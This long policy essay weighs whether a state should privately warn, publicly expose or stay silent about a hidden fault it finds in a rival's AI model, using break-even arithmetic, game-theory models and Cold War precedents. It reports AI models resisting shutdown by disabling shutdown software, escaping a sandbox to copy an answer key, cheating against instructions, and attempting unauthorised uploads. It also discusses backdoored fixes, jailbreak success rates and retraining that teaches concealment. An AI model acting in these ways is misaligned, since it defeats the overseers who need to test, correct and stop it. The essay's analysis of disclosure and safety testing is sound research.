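| Dangerous AI abilities advance everywhere | Unlikely, since a list of symptoms teaches nobody to build a stronger model | Possible, since methods that draw out hidden abilities can also raise performance |
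| B gains on A | B gets a more reliable logistics model if it finds the cause | B can apply the methods to every later model as well |
| A exposes sensitive information | The model's version and the conditions of the test may reveal the theft | B also learns what A's testers can and cannot detect |
| B gets an opening to do harm | Small, because neither side touches the other's systems | Larger if the two sides test together and one tampers with the shared tools |

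If A only describes the fault, the serious risk to A is revealing that it stole B's model, which would not arise if the model were open-weight. If A also supplied a fix as code or training data, it could hide a backdoor in the fix, so B would be foolish to install it.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than other areas. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made about a system, and protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. The researchers consider evaluations harder to share, partly because whoever has a good test for a dangerous ability can also train a model to score higher on it. They add that tests for false or biased output reveal much less than tests for cyberattack skills. On that view, A could safely describe a check for whether B's model reports supply figures honestly. A check for which networks B's agents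 can break into would be much more sensitive, even though unauthorized entry is the part of the fault that threatens A.

Their suggestions for protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should tell whom what. If A and B had agreed on such rules, A's warning could follow a set form and leave out everything else. The two governments are now setting up a direct line. According to the American treasury secretary's speech, quoted in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the line is for each side to report serious incidents with its own models, so a message about the other side's model would not obviously belong on it.

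### Whether a warning speeds the rival up

The usual objection to helping a rival with AI safety is that the same help has other uses. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow American values or Communist Party ideology equally well. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can be used to train models to carry them out. Research that reads a model's internal activity is done mostly to check that models are safe. In a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

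RAND worries more that a rival may take greater risks with a safer system. American officials once declined to give Pakistan nuclear locks for a similar reason, fearing that it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. China might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable model into military use, where it could set off a crisis. RAND partly accepts the counterargument that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up.

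This is a good argument against teaching B how to find or fix faults, but a weaker one against telling B that a fault exists. A warning such as "Your logistics model leaves steps out of its reports when these conditions hold" contains no training method. It would probably slow B down at first, since B's officers would have to withdraw the model or go back to checking its figures by hand. RAND prefers that the two countries work on incident reporting and risk procedures, which carry less technical detail, and a bare description of a fault closely resembles an incident report. RAND concedes that some non-technical cooperation could also have the seatbelt effect, and a warning could have it once B had found the cause and regained confidence in the model.

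If A only describes the behavior, B may repair the wrong thing. Its engineers could retrain the model on the conditions A listed until the omissions stop, leaving a model that behaves well under those conditions but conceals its actions under others. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated investigator did worst on models that had learned not to confess, so this concealment could be harder to find than the original omissions. A could reduce the danger by explaining how to look for the cause, but that is the kind of help RAND warns about.

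As a rule of thumb, Sheehan writes that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure either number with much confidence, and the rule supports disclosure more strongly for some faults than for others. A logistics model is useful mostly because it reports honestly, so fixing dishonest reporting would raise its safety and military value by similar amounts. Teaching the cyber agents not to enter networks without authorization would protect A directly and add less to what B's forces can do, though more obedient agents would still be better weapons.

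A could therefore warn B about the agents but not the supply figures, which would remove most of the danger to A and keep much of its intelligence advantage. This works only if the two behaviours have separate causes, or if B's engineers stop looking once they have fixed the first. If one training flaw produced both, a competent repair would probably remove both, and A would lose its advantage anyway.

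### Chinese views on sharing

Chinese leaders have asked for much of what a warning would provide. In the summer of 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In September China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, with an English version, which raises the question of whether AI's "self-accelerating trend" could exceed human control. Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column in The Korea Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, also cites a paper co-written by DeepSeek's chief executive that calls agents' behaviour potentially untrustworthy. RAND notes that senior staff at some Chinese institutions working on AI safety have voiced concern about risks to the whole planet and support for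 international cooperation.

Beijing has also dismissed some Western warnings as "fearmongering", and it sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies discuss, and suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they encounter them. A Chinese official who shares either view would probably hear an American warning as advice to slow down. A warning about a specific fault that Chinese engineers can reproduce differs from a general appeal for caution, but officials may not separate the two when both come from Washington.

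Xu's argument is also getting weaker. The American company Frontier Security reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. In October a group of investigators with roots in California said it had detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents. It said it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. OpenAI gave a very similar explanation for the Australian case.

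A Chinese warning about an American model would meet similar suspicion. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow American AI down, saying a slowdown could help China get ahead, and he told CBS News in November that China "has no guardrails". An American official who believed that could easily dismiss a Chinese report of misalignment. China would still have a strong motive to send one, because most known incidents have come from American laboratories.

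Thorbecke would rather have companies and researchers exchange information directly, because a line between governments is used only after something has gone wrong and regulators may not keep up with the technology. Sheehan also sees a place for talks outside government on less sensitive subjects. Direct contact could work for a fault in an open-weight model, which a researcher in one country can report to a developer in the other without involving an intelligence agency. It could not work for B's military model, because any researcher who reported a fault would have to explain how they knew about it.

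Companies have their own reasons to prefer a private warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputation, which is already a disadvantage for them abroad. A private warning would let such a laboratory repair its model without losing foreign customers. But the same weak reputation gives A's government a reason to publish what it found, if it wants buyers around the world to stop using Chinese models.

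## The case that a state would publish the finding to discredit its rival

A could also publish the finding. If the governments and companies that buy B's models learned that one of those models deceives its operators, some would buy elsewhere, quite possibly from A's companies. Officials in A who want to ban B's models would have better evidence. On this view, A would disclose the fault mainly to hurt B, and B would find out when everyone else did.

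The United States already publishes tests of Chinese models as a matter of policy, and private companies publish their own. But these tests mostly concern weaknesses in models that anyone can obtain, so they are a loose precedent for disclosing a hidden objective in a military model.

### Official tests of Chinese models

In his 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The centre's job also includes assessing security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using rivals' AI systems.

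In September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

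More recently, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the date by which it planned to release the weights. They did not mention giving Moonshot any notice, so the company may have learned of the results when the public did.

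CAISI followed this on 17 September with an assessment of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Zhipu's American competitor Anthropic.

These results describe what a model could do for a malicious user and how easily that user could get round its safeguards, not whether the model has a hidden objective. Officials also fear that Chinese models contain backdoors, but nobody has produced solid evidence of one, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

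CAISI may not keep publishing. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre in November as having a new name, no permanent leader and no new published research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The GLM-5.3 assessment came out a month later, so one could suspect the government of publishing faults in Chinese models while keeping quiet about American ones. That would fit the theory, but the Associated Press did not say which reports Congress was asking about.

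### Faults that both sides share

Private testers have come closer to finding evidence of misalignment. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for a customer in Tibet, and a more recent test showed a similar pattern. In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt described the user as working for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was the worst, with roughly 130% more vulnerabilities than it produced for a neutral user. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five.

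Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, but it still recommended blocking Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure. So a published fault can support a ban even when nobody has shown it was deliberate.

The finding about Kimi K3 that Frontier Security published in August is less damaging to China than it first appears. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the firm was testing the model's defensive skills in an environment that was meant to be closed, but a misconfiguration had left outbound internet access open. Kimi K3 found the open connection, downloaded the answer key and copied the solution. It did not attack anyone, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped test environments in the preceding weeks and then hacked real companies.

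Frontier Security argued that Kimi K3 was still the greater worry because anyone can download it, while the American models were unreleased or running with deliberately lowered safeguards. Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive, called Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model" in Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. According to Forkast, Frontier Security also disagrees with the UK AISI, whose software it used to build the testing environment, about whether the default settings should have been tighter.

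Another security firm, Irregular, told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly violated that instruction to reach correct answers. However, Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, though in tests that did not forbid it.

To discredit B in particular, A needs a fault that its own models do not have. Cheating on tests is easy to demonstrate, but American models do it too, so publishing an example mostly gives people a reason to distrust AI agents in general. A backdoor that served Beijing would do far more damage to Chinese companies, but it is also the hardest fault for outsiders to prove. The Booz Allen result falls between the two, since the American model wrote more secure code for the same government user, but so far it rests on a single experiment.

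### Whether bad publicity works

Publication seems to influence officials more than customers. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. It cites the government's verdict on GLM-5.3 and recommends, among other steps, building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running and working with allies on lasting rules.

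The committees also describe a case in which publicity alone failed. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Something similar may be happening with AI. CAISI itself noted in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since that January. In October 2026, after a year of unfavourable findings, a new DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after its release. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can choose between models. The ranking comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, and appears in Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek might have grown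 faster without the bad publicity, but it still has plenty of customers.

Government buyers have reacted more strongly. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and argues that American efforts to spread doubt about Chinese models have largely paid off. The article doesn't trace the order to any particular test result, and officials had other reasons to distrust a Chinese supplier.

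The case for export controls depends less on faults in the models. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips it could not legally import and of using the output of American models as training data. Evidence that the model cheats on tests would add little to either accusation.

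### Public accusations from China

China has also made public accusations about American technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and the regulator did not publish a test that others could repeat. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, so the accusation could push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers.

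China would gain less at home from publishing a fault in an American language model. Its regulator must approve every generative AI service in the country and has approved no leading American model, so those models have few lawful customers there to lose. The audience would be buyers in other countries, where Chinese and American companies compete.

Chinese officials may not need to discover much themselves, because American companies have publicly described their own agents' break-ins. Chinese companies reveal less. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu once kept a public list of the software flaws GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state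 databases. If the United States published a fault in a Chinese model, the fault would therefore be more likely to be new to the public, which gives Washington a stronger reason to publish than Beijing has.

### What open weights change

When the fault is in an open-weight model, A has no secret source to protect and little reason to wait, because other testers can download the same model and may publish first. The owner can't recall copies already downloaded, so A's own companies may still be running the faulty model. Publishing the finding warns those companies and embarrasses B, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which A cared about more.

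Anyone can also check the claim, as happened in October 2026 when the Canadian company Cohere accused an Alibaba model of trying to upload a test file to a server in Beijing. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. Outside researchers suspected that the upload attempt was a habit from training, since Alibaba may have trained the model in practice environments that routinely stored files on its own cloud. Some also thought Cohere had steered the model in follow-up tests, though Cohere said the original attempt happened without steering.

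Cohere sells competing models, so it had a motive to exaggerate, but readers did not have to rely on its word. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Cohere published the raw records with a script for reproducing the behaviour, and acknowledged that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a service handling 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts.

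These examples are weak evidence of whether A would publish a fault it found in stolen weights. The testers were all examining models that anyone could use, and several of them had a product or a policy to promote. An intelligence agency has a source to protect and no such instruction to publish. The examples are also a biased sample because withheld findings don't appear in the public record. The House committees, for example, received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to an otherwise public report.

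B's military model has no foreign customers, so publishing the finding would not cost B any sales of it. A could try to embarrass B's armed forces or make their officers doubt the model, but it would have to give up its intelligence advantage to do so. Publication makes more commercial sense if the military model came from an openly released one that B's companies sell abroad and that has the same fault. But B's engineers would then probably check the military version too.

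### A warning or propaganda

Anything A publishes also reaches B's engineers, who can use a good public report as they would a private warning. They may even find it easier to use, because other researchers will try to reproduce the result and argue about its cause. Some Chinese models have improved on published safety tests. Fangcun found that the October DeepSeek model did better than earlier V4 versions in several safety tests, and CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, was potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Neither group showed that public criticism caused the improvement, and companies have commercial reasons to fix such problems anyway.

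A public accusation also gives B's leaders a reason to deny the fault. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, and Beijing called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Moscow likewise denied the American accusation over the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Still, the September accusation did not end diplomacy, and twelve days later the American treasury secretary said the two countries had established an AI dialogue.

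How A publishes probably matters too. CAISI's DeepSeek results came with Lutnick's boast that "American AI dominates", and a Chinese reader could easily take the security figures for advertising. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article in the German outlet The Decoder on a later CAISI report, suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda. CAISI had found that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening, while an independent index showed it holding roughly steady. But CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese models, which an agency interested only in propaganda would have less reason to do. It judged GLM-5.2, for example, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

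B would find it harder to dismiss a finding from its own researchers. Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of the DeepSeek model through its public interface, without money or special access from the company. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. This behaviour is much closer to misalignment than anything in the CAISI reports, and no foreign government published the finding. If A mainly wanted B to repair an open-weight model, helping a group like Fangcun find the fault would be a reasonable approach.

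For the military model, B's leaders could deny everything in public while their engineers quietly ran the tests. The engineers could do this only if A had published enough detail for them to repeat the tests, and A probably wouldn't do that if it were hiding the theft.

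## How large the shared danger must be before a warning pays

If state A warns B, it gives up an intelligence advantage now to reduce the chance of a disaster that may never happen. People who favour secrecy and those who favour a private warning could largely agree on which factors A should weigh. They differ over how large each factor is, and most of all over how likely the disaster is.

### A break-even calculation

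A private warning pays when

b × f × p × L > V + S + G

This inequality is only an illustration. It comes from no published source, and neither do the numbers that go into it below.

- p is the chance that, without a warning, the fault causes a disaster that also hits A.
- L is what A would lose in that disaster.
- b is the chance that B believes the warning.
- f is the share of the risk that B removes if it acts.
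- V is the value to A of using the fault.
- S is the cost to A of exposing its sources.
- G is what B gains from a sounder system, which A counts as its own loss.

Suppose L is 1,000, b is 0.5, f is 0.4, V is 3, S is 2 and G is 1. Only the proportions matter. A's loss from the disaster is about 333 times the fault's value as a weapon. A warning saves A 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 units for every disaster that would otherwise happen, but A loses 6 units for certain by giving it. The break-even p is therefore 6 / 200 = 3%. A should warn B if it thinks the chance of a shared disaster is above 3%, and otherwise keep quiet.

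The 3% covers the whole period in which B would use a faulty model, not a single year. If B's later models inherited the fault for five years and V stayed at 3 throughout, a chance of about 0.6% a year would be enough to make a warning worthwhile.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even p if the input halves | Break-even p if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, chance B believes A | 0.5 | 6% | 1.5% |
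| f, share of risk B removes | 0.4 | 6% | 1.5% |
| L, A's loss | 1,000 | 6% | 1.5% |
| V, value of using the fault | 3 | 2.25% | 4.5% |
| S, cost of exposing sources | 2 | 2.5% | 4% |
| G, gain to B | 1 | 2.75% | 3.5% |

The inputs on the left side of the inequality matter more because they multiply each other, while the costs on the right are only added. L matters most in practice, since b and f cannot exceed 1 and nobody knows L to within a factor of ten. If L were 100, the break-even p would be 30%. Changing V alone would give the same break-even p only if the fault were worth 19 times as much to A.

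If L is below 30, no value of p is high enough to justify a warning. L is probably below 30 for false stock counts in another country's depots.

A has much less reason to warn B about a backdoor that only its planter can trigger. Ordinary use will almost never set it off, so let p be 0.1%. The warning is then worth 0.2 units to A, which would lose 6 by giving it. Even if B were certain to believe A and removed the whole risk, the warning would be worth only 1 unit. A doesn't know the trigger, so it may be unable to use the backdoor itself, but with V set at zero it would still lose 3 units, 15 times the benefit. A would keep quiet in every version of this case except one, in which a third country planted the backdoor and might use it to turn B's agents against A. There, p depends on that country's plans and is no longer near zero.

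### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that A is certain to keep V if it says nothing, but a disaster would end that advantage too. Correcting for this lowers the break-even p only from 3% to 2.96%. The chance of losing V without a disaster has a larger effect. If there is an even chance that B replaces the model or finds the fault before A can use it, the expected value of V is 1.5 and the break-even p falls to 2.25%.

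The formula makes a similar error on the other side. It counts all of V and G as losses to A even when B ignores the warning, keeps using the faulty model and gains nothing. A loses S either way, because B will look for the leak whether or not it believes the warning. If A loses V and G only when B believes the warning, the break-even p is 2%. The correction is larger when A has little credibility. With b at 0.1, the simple formula requires a p of 15% and the corrected one 6%. The correction is probably too generous, since even a sceptical B might start checking the model's figures, but it suggests that expecting disbelief is a weaker reason for silence than it seems.

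A might also get something in return for a warning. If A thinks that warning B now makes B likelier to warn A later, and values that at 2 units, the break-even falls from 3% to 2%. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model a related bargain in which a country that leads a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The bargain can be self-enforcing even when neither side can perfectly observe the other. A single large transfer doesn't work, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. B could likewise take a single warning and give nothing back, so A would have more reason to expect something in return if both countries kept finding faults in each other's models.

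Some experimental evidence supports reciprocity. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development. But they were choosing how to develop a technology and had no secret information to disclose.

A government's agencies will also estimate p differently. Suppose three agencies in A put it at 1%, 2% and 12%. The average is 5%, which is high enough under the formula to justify a warning, but two of the three agencies would vote against one. If the American board for software flaws voted on such a case, it could reject a warning that its members' average estimate justifies. If the agency that stole the weights decides alone, only its estimate counts.

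Finally, A can disclose only part of what it knows. Describing only the symptom might bring S and G close to zero, which would halve what A loses by warning, but it would also make the warning harder to believe and the fault harder to repair. If b × f also halves, the break-even stays at 3%, and the full warning is better for any greater danger. Partial disclosure is therefore most attractive when A can hide how it found the fault without weakening the proof, for example when the same fault appears in a public version of the model.

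*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a small game in which the defender does better when an adviser reveals only part of what it knows. The adviser, whom both players trust, knows which of four situations they are in. If it tells them everything, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals two of the situations and sends the same uninformative message in the other two, the defender's expected payoff rises to 3/4. State A differs from this adviser because it is a player with its own interests, and B has good reason to distrust it. The game is also zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss and there is no disaster that both want to avoid.

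### A model of hoarding software flaws

The formal model closest to A's choice is about ordinary software. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) describes two states whose networks run the same programs. When a state discovers a flaw, it can stockpile it or report it to the software's maker, who fixes it immediately for everyone. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, the advantages cancel. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also loses δ (delta), between 0 and 1, to criminals and other outsiders. Neither state knows whether its rival discovered the flaw first.

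Their formulas give the following expected payoffs to one state when the two are equally skilled and δ is 0.2.

| | Rival stockpiles | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| State stockpiles | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| State reports | −0.3 | 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state gets a higher payoff from stockpiling whatever its rival does, so both stockpile and each ends up with −0.2, although each would have had 0 if both had reported.

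When the two states are equally skilled, one of them reports once δ passes one third. A state that holds a flaw is its only holder one time in three, so the secret is worth a third of its full value on average, and the state reports when the harm from leaving the flaw open is greater than that. When skills differ, the weaker state reports at a lower δ. If one state is twice as likely as the other to find a flaw, the weaker one reports once δ passes 0.2, while the stronger would keep stockpiling until 0.5. Both states reporting is stable only when δ is 1, because a state that expects its rival to report everything loses nothing by keeping its own finds secret.

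The result therefore depends heavily on how often two states find the same flaw. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft flaws from 2002 to 2004 in which other people rediscovered about 8% of the flaws before they became public. With a rediscovery rate of 10%, the same calculation gives equally skilled states a threshold of about 0.82, so they would tolerate a great deal of crime before reporting anything.

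AI may be raising that rate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how companies should release AI systems with dangerous uses, argues that as the cost of searching for software flaws approaches zero, adversaries will find a flaw even if nobody discloses it. Secrets would then be less valuable, and a state would give up less by reporting them. The auditing experiments suggest that hidden objectives are harder to search for than bugs, so A's finding might stay exclusive for longer. If B did find the fault quickly, V would fall, but B would also have less need of a warning.

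The second game in the 2010 paper lets states attack. The first to use a flaw gains 1 and the other loses 1, and the game leaves out any general harm from crime. A state that is quicker to attack than its rival never reports, however unskilled it is at finding flaws. A state reports only if it is slower to attack and unlikely enough to be the only one that found the flaw.

Both games leave out much of A's problem. In them, the maker always believes the report and repairs the flaw at once, which amounts to setting b and f to 1. Reporting exposes no sources, and attacks always succeed and never lead to escalation. Most important, both states run the same software, so a state that reports a flaw also protects itself. In A's case, the closest equivalent to δ is the harm that crosses the border. The games fit better when the flaw is in an open-weight model that both countries use.

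*ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a way for states to avoid the dilemma with software flaws. States would describe the flaws they hold in a standard machine-readable form, so that a system could compare them and help reduce the stockpiles while keeping their contents confidential. From a similar comparison of AI faults, A could learn at most that B already knew about the fault. The comparison couldn't help if B hadn't noticed the fault, which is when a warning matters.

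### Models of races with a shared disaster

Models of technology races include accidents, which the software games leave out. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) has the most detailed model of information in such races. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by the same amount. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η (eta) measures enmity.

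State A's expected payoff is then

(A's safety × chance A wins) + (1 − η) × (B's safety × chance B wins)

The second term is the value to A of a safer B. Suppose a warning raises B's safety from 0.5 to 0.7 and B wins. A gains 0.16 of the prize if η is 0.2 and 0.02 if η is 0.9. If η is 1, A gains nothing, because it regards B's success as no better than a disaster. L in the break-even formula should therefore measure how much worse a disaster would be for A than B's system working as B intends. This correction is small for supply software, but it could remove most of the reason to warn about a system that could give B lasting military dominance.

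Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. The first is always at least as safe as the second. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance nearly settles it. In one worked example, the two effects balance when a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the safety scale.

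The missile race illustrates this. In 1957, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

From a warning about its logistics model, B would also learn that its system is worse than it thought and that A is capable enough to know this. If B concluded that it was far behind, it might compete less. If the race was close and decisive, B might rush out a replacement with even less testing. The formula has no term for this effect, and it isn't obvious whether such a term would be positive or negative. The paper's model doesn't settle this either, because it deals with information about how strong states are, and a fault is something B doesn't know about itself. The model also fixes in advance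 who knows what. Letting states choose what to disclose is one of the extensions that the paper leaves to later research.

Two papers from 2026 add a danger that grows as AI gets ahead of safety work. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each race or pause while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing cannot last and the leader slows down. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time.

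In the middle case, a warning could do more than get one model fixed. If evidence of misalignment convinced B that the danger was greater than it had thought, both countries might move from racing to restraint, and the benefit to A could be much larger than f × L. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. But the firms they model already know how great the danger is, so their results can't show whether a rival's warning would change B's mind.

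*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a kind of disclosure. In its main example, three companies racing one another get from automated coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months. If every company published its capability findings at once, they would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear all of the danger its research added. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. The disclosures in his model share discoveries that help everyone advance, and a report that B's model has a hidden objective is almost the opposite.

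*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. G is then that multiple times whatever capability B gains from the repair. This payoff doesn't include a disaster, so L drops out, and A would warn B only if the news set B back, as it might at first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that knows whether it would abuse a decisive advantage in AI and a rival that doesn't know this. In games like this, a signal is informative when sending it would hurt a hostile state more than a friendly one. By that logic, A's sacrifice of V might persuade B that A's intentions are good, and the resulting trust would make up for part of the loss. However, the paper doesn't cover faults in AI models.

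### Agreeing on p

None of these models includes a state that knows of a dangerous fault in its rival's system and must decide whether to disclose it. They help show the direction of each input's effect, but the size of p has to come from evidence about a particular AI model. Published figures for AI catastrophe are of little use for estimating p. Gan runs his calculations with a 75% chance of catastrophe and again with 25%, and says these are assumptions for a scenario. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which consists of the project's own judgements.

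A and B could make more progress by splitting p into parts. For example, there might be a 50% chance that B's operations create the conditions that bring out the fault, a 20% chance that B's agents then enter A's systems, and a 30% chance that they do disastrous damage before anybody stops them. The product is 3%, exactly the break-even point. If one official put the last figure at 5% and another put it at 60%, their values of p would be 0.5% and 6%, and they would make opposite recommendations despite agreeing about everything else.

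Agreement on p might not be enough to decide whether to warn the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. In the formula, those officials would give G a very high value, and with G at 100 the break-even p rises to 52.5%. That position is hard to defend for a supply model, and easier for a system that both governments expect to decide which of them dominates.

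For most faults, though, an estimate of p that both camps in A accepted would largely decide the matter. An estimate that B also accepted would do more, because B will spend money on a repair only if its own estimate justifies it. The first two parts of p can be measured, since B knows how it uses the model and A's testers can count how often the agents leave a mock network when the conditions are right. The third is hard to estimate, because the mild incidents of 2026 don't show how often a worse one would follow.

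## What governments have done with knowledge of a rival's dangerous failures

Break-even arithmetic leaves out how officials behave, and the best evidence on that comes from the Cold War and the decade after it. American officials kept quiet when they learned that a Soviet nuclear waste tank had exploded, but went public when they learned that anthrax had escaped from a Soviet military site. They also described nuclear safety devices to Moscow, invited Russian officers to watch for missile launches with them, and signed an agreement on reporting unexplained nuclear incidents. The large difference from A's case is that in most of these cases somebody in the Soviet Union already knew what had gone wrong.

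### The waste tank at Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling system had failed unnoticed, Thomas Rabl explains in a 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal. The waste heated to 350°C and blew off a 160-ton concrete cover, and the wind scattered radioactive material over an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities emptied and demolished more than 20 villages without saying why. Mayak's workers lived in a closed city and had signed oaths of secrecy, as Brown explains in *The Kyshtym Explosion*. The accident took its name from the nearby town of Kyshtym.

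The news reached the CIA in garbled form within eight months. The agency's reports appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. On 23 May 1958 the CIA recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair kept mentioning an accidental atomic explosion that spring. A report from March 1959 described closed food shops and townspeople "hysterical with fear". In February 1961 the agency circulated an informant's account of the government burning down villages after letting the residents leave with only the clothes they wore. The same man dated the explosion to March 1958 and couldn't tell whether it was nuclear or chemical. The CIA's reports placed the explosion in the right region and described some of its consequences, but they gave different dates and none established the cause.

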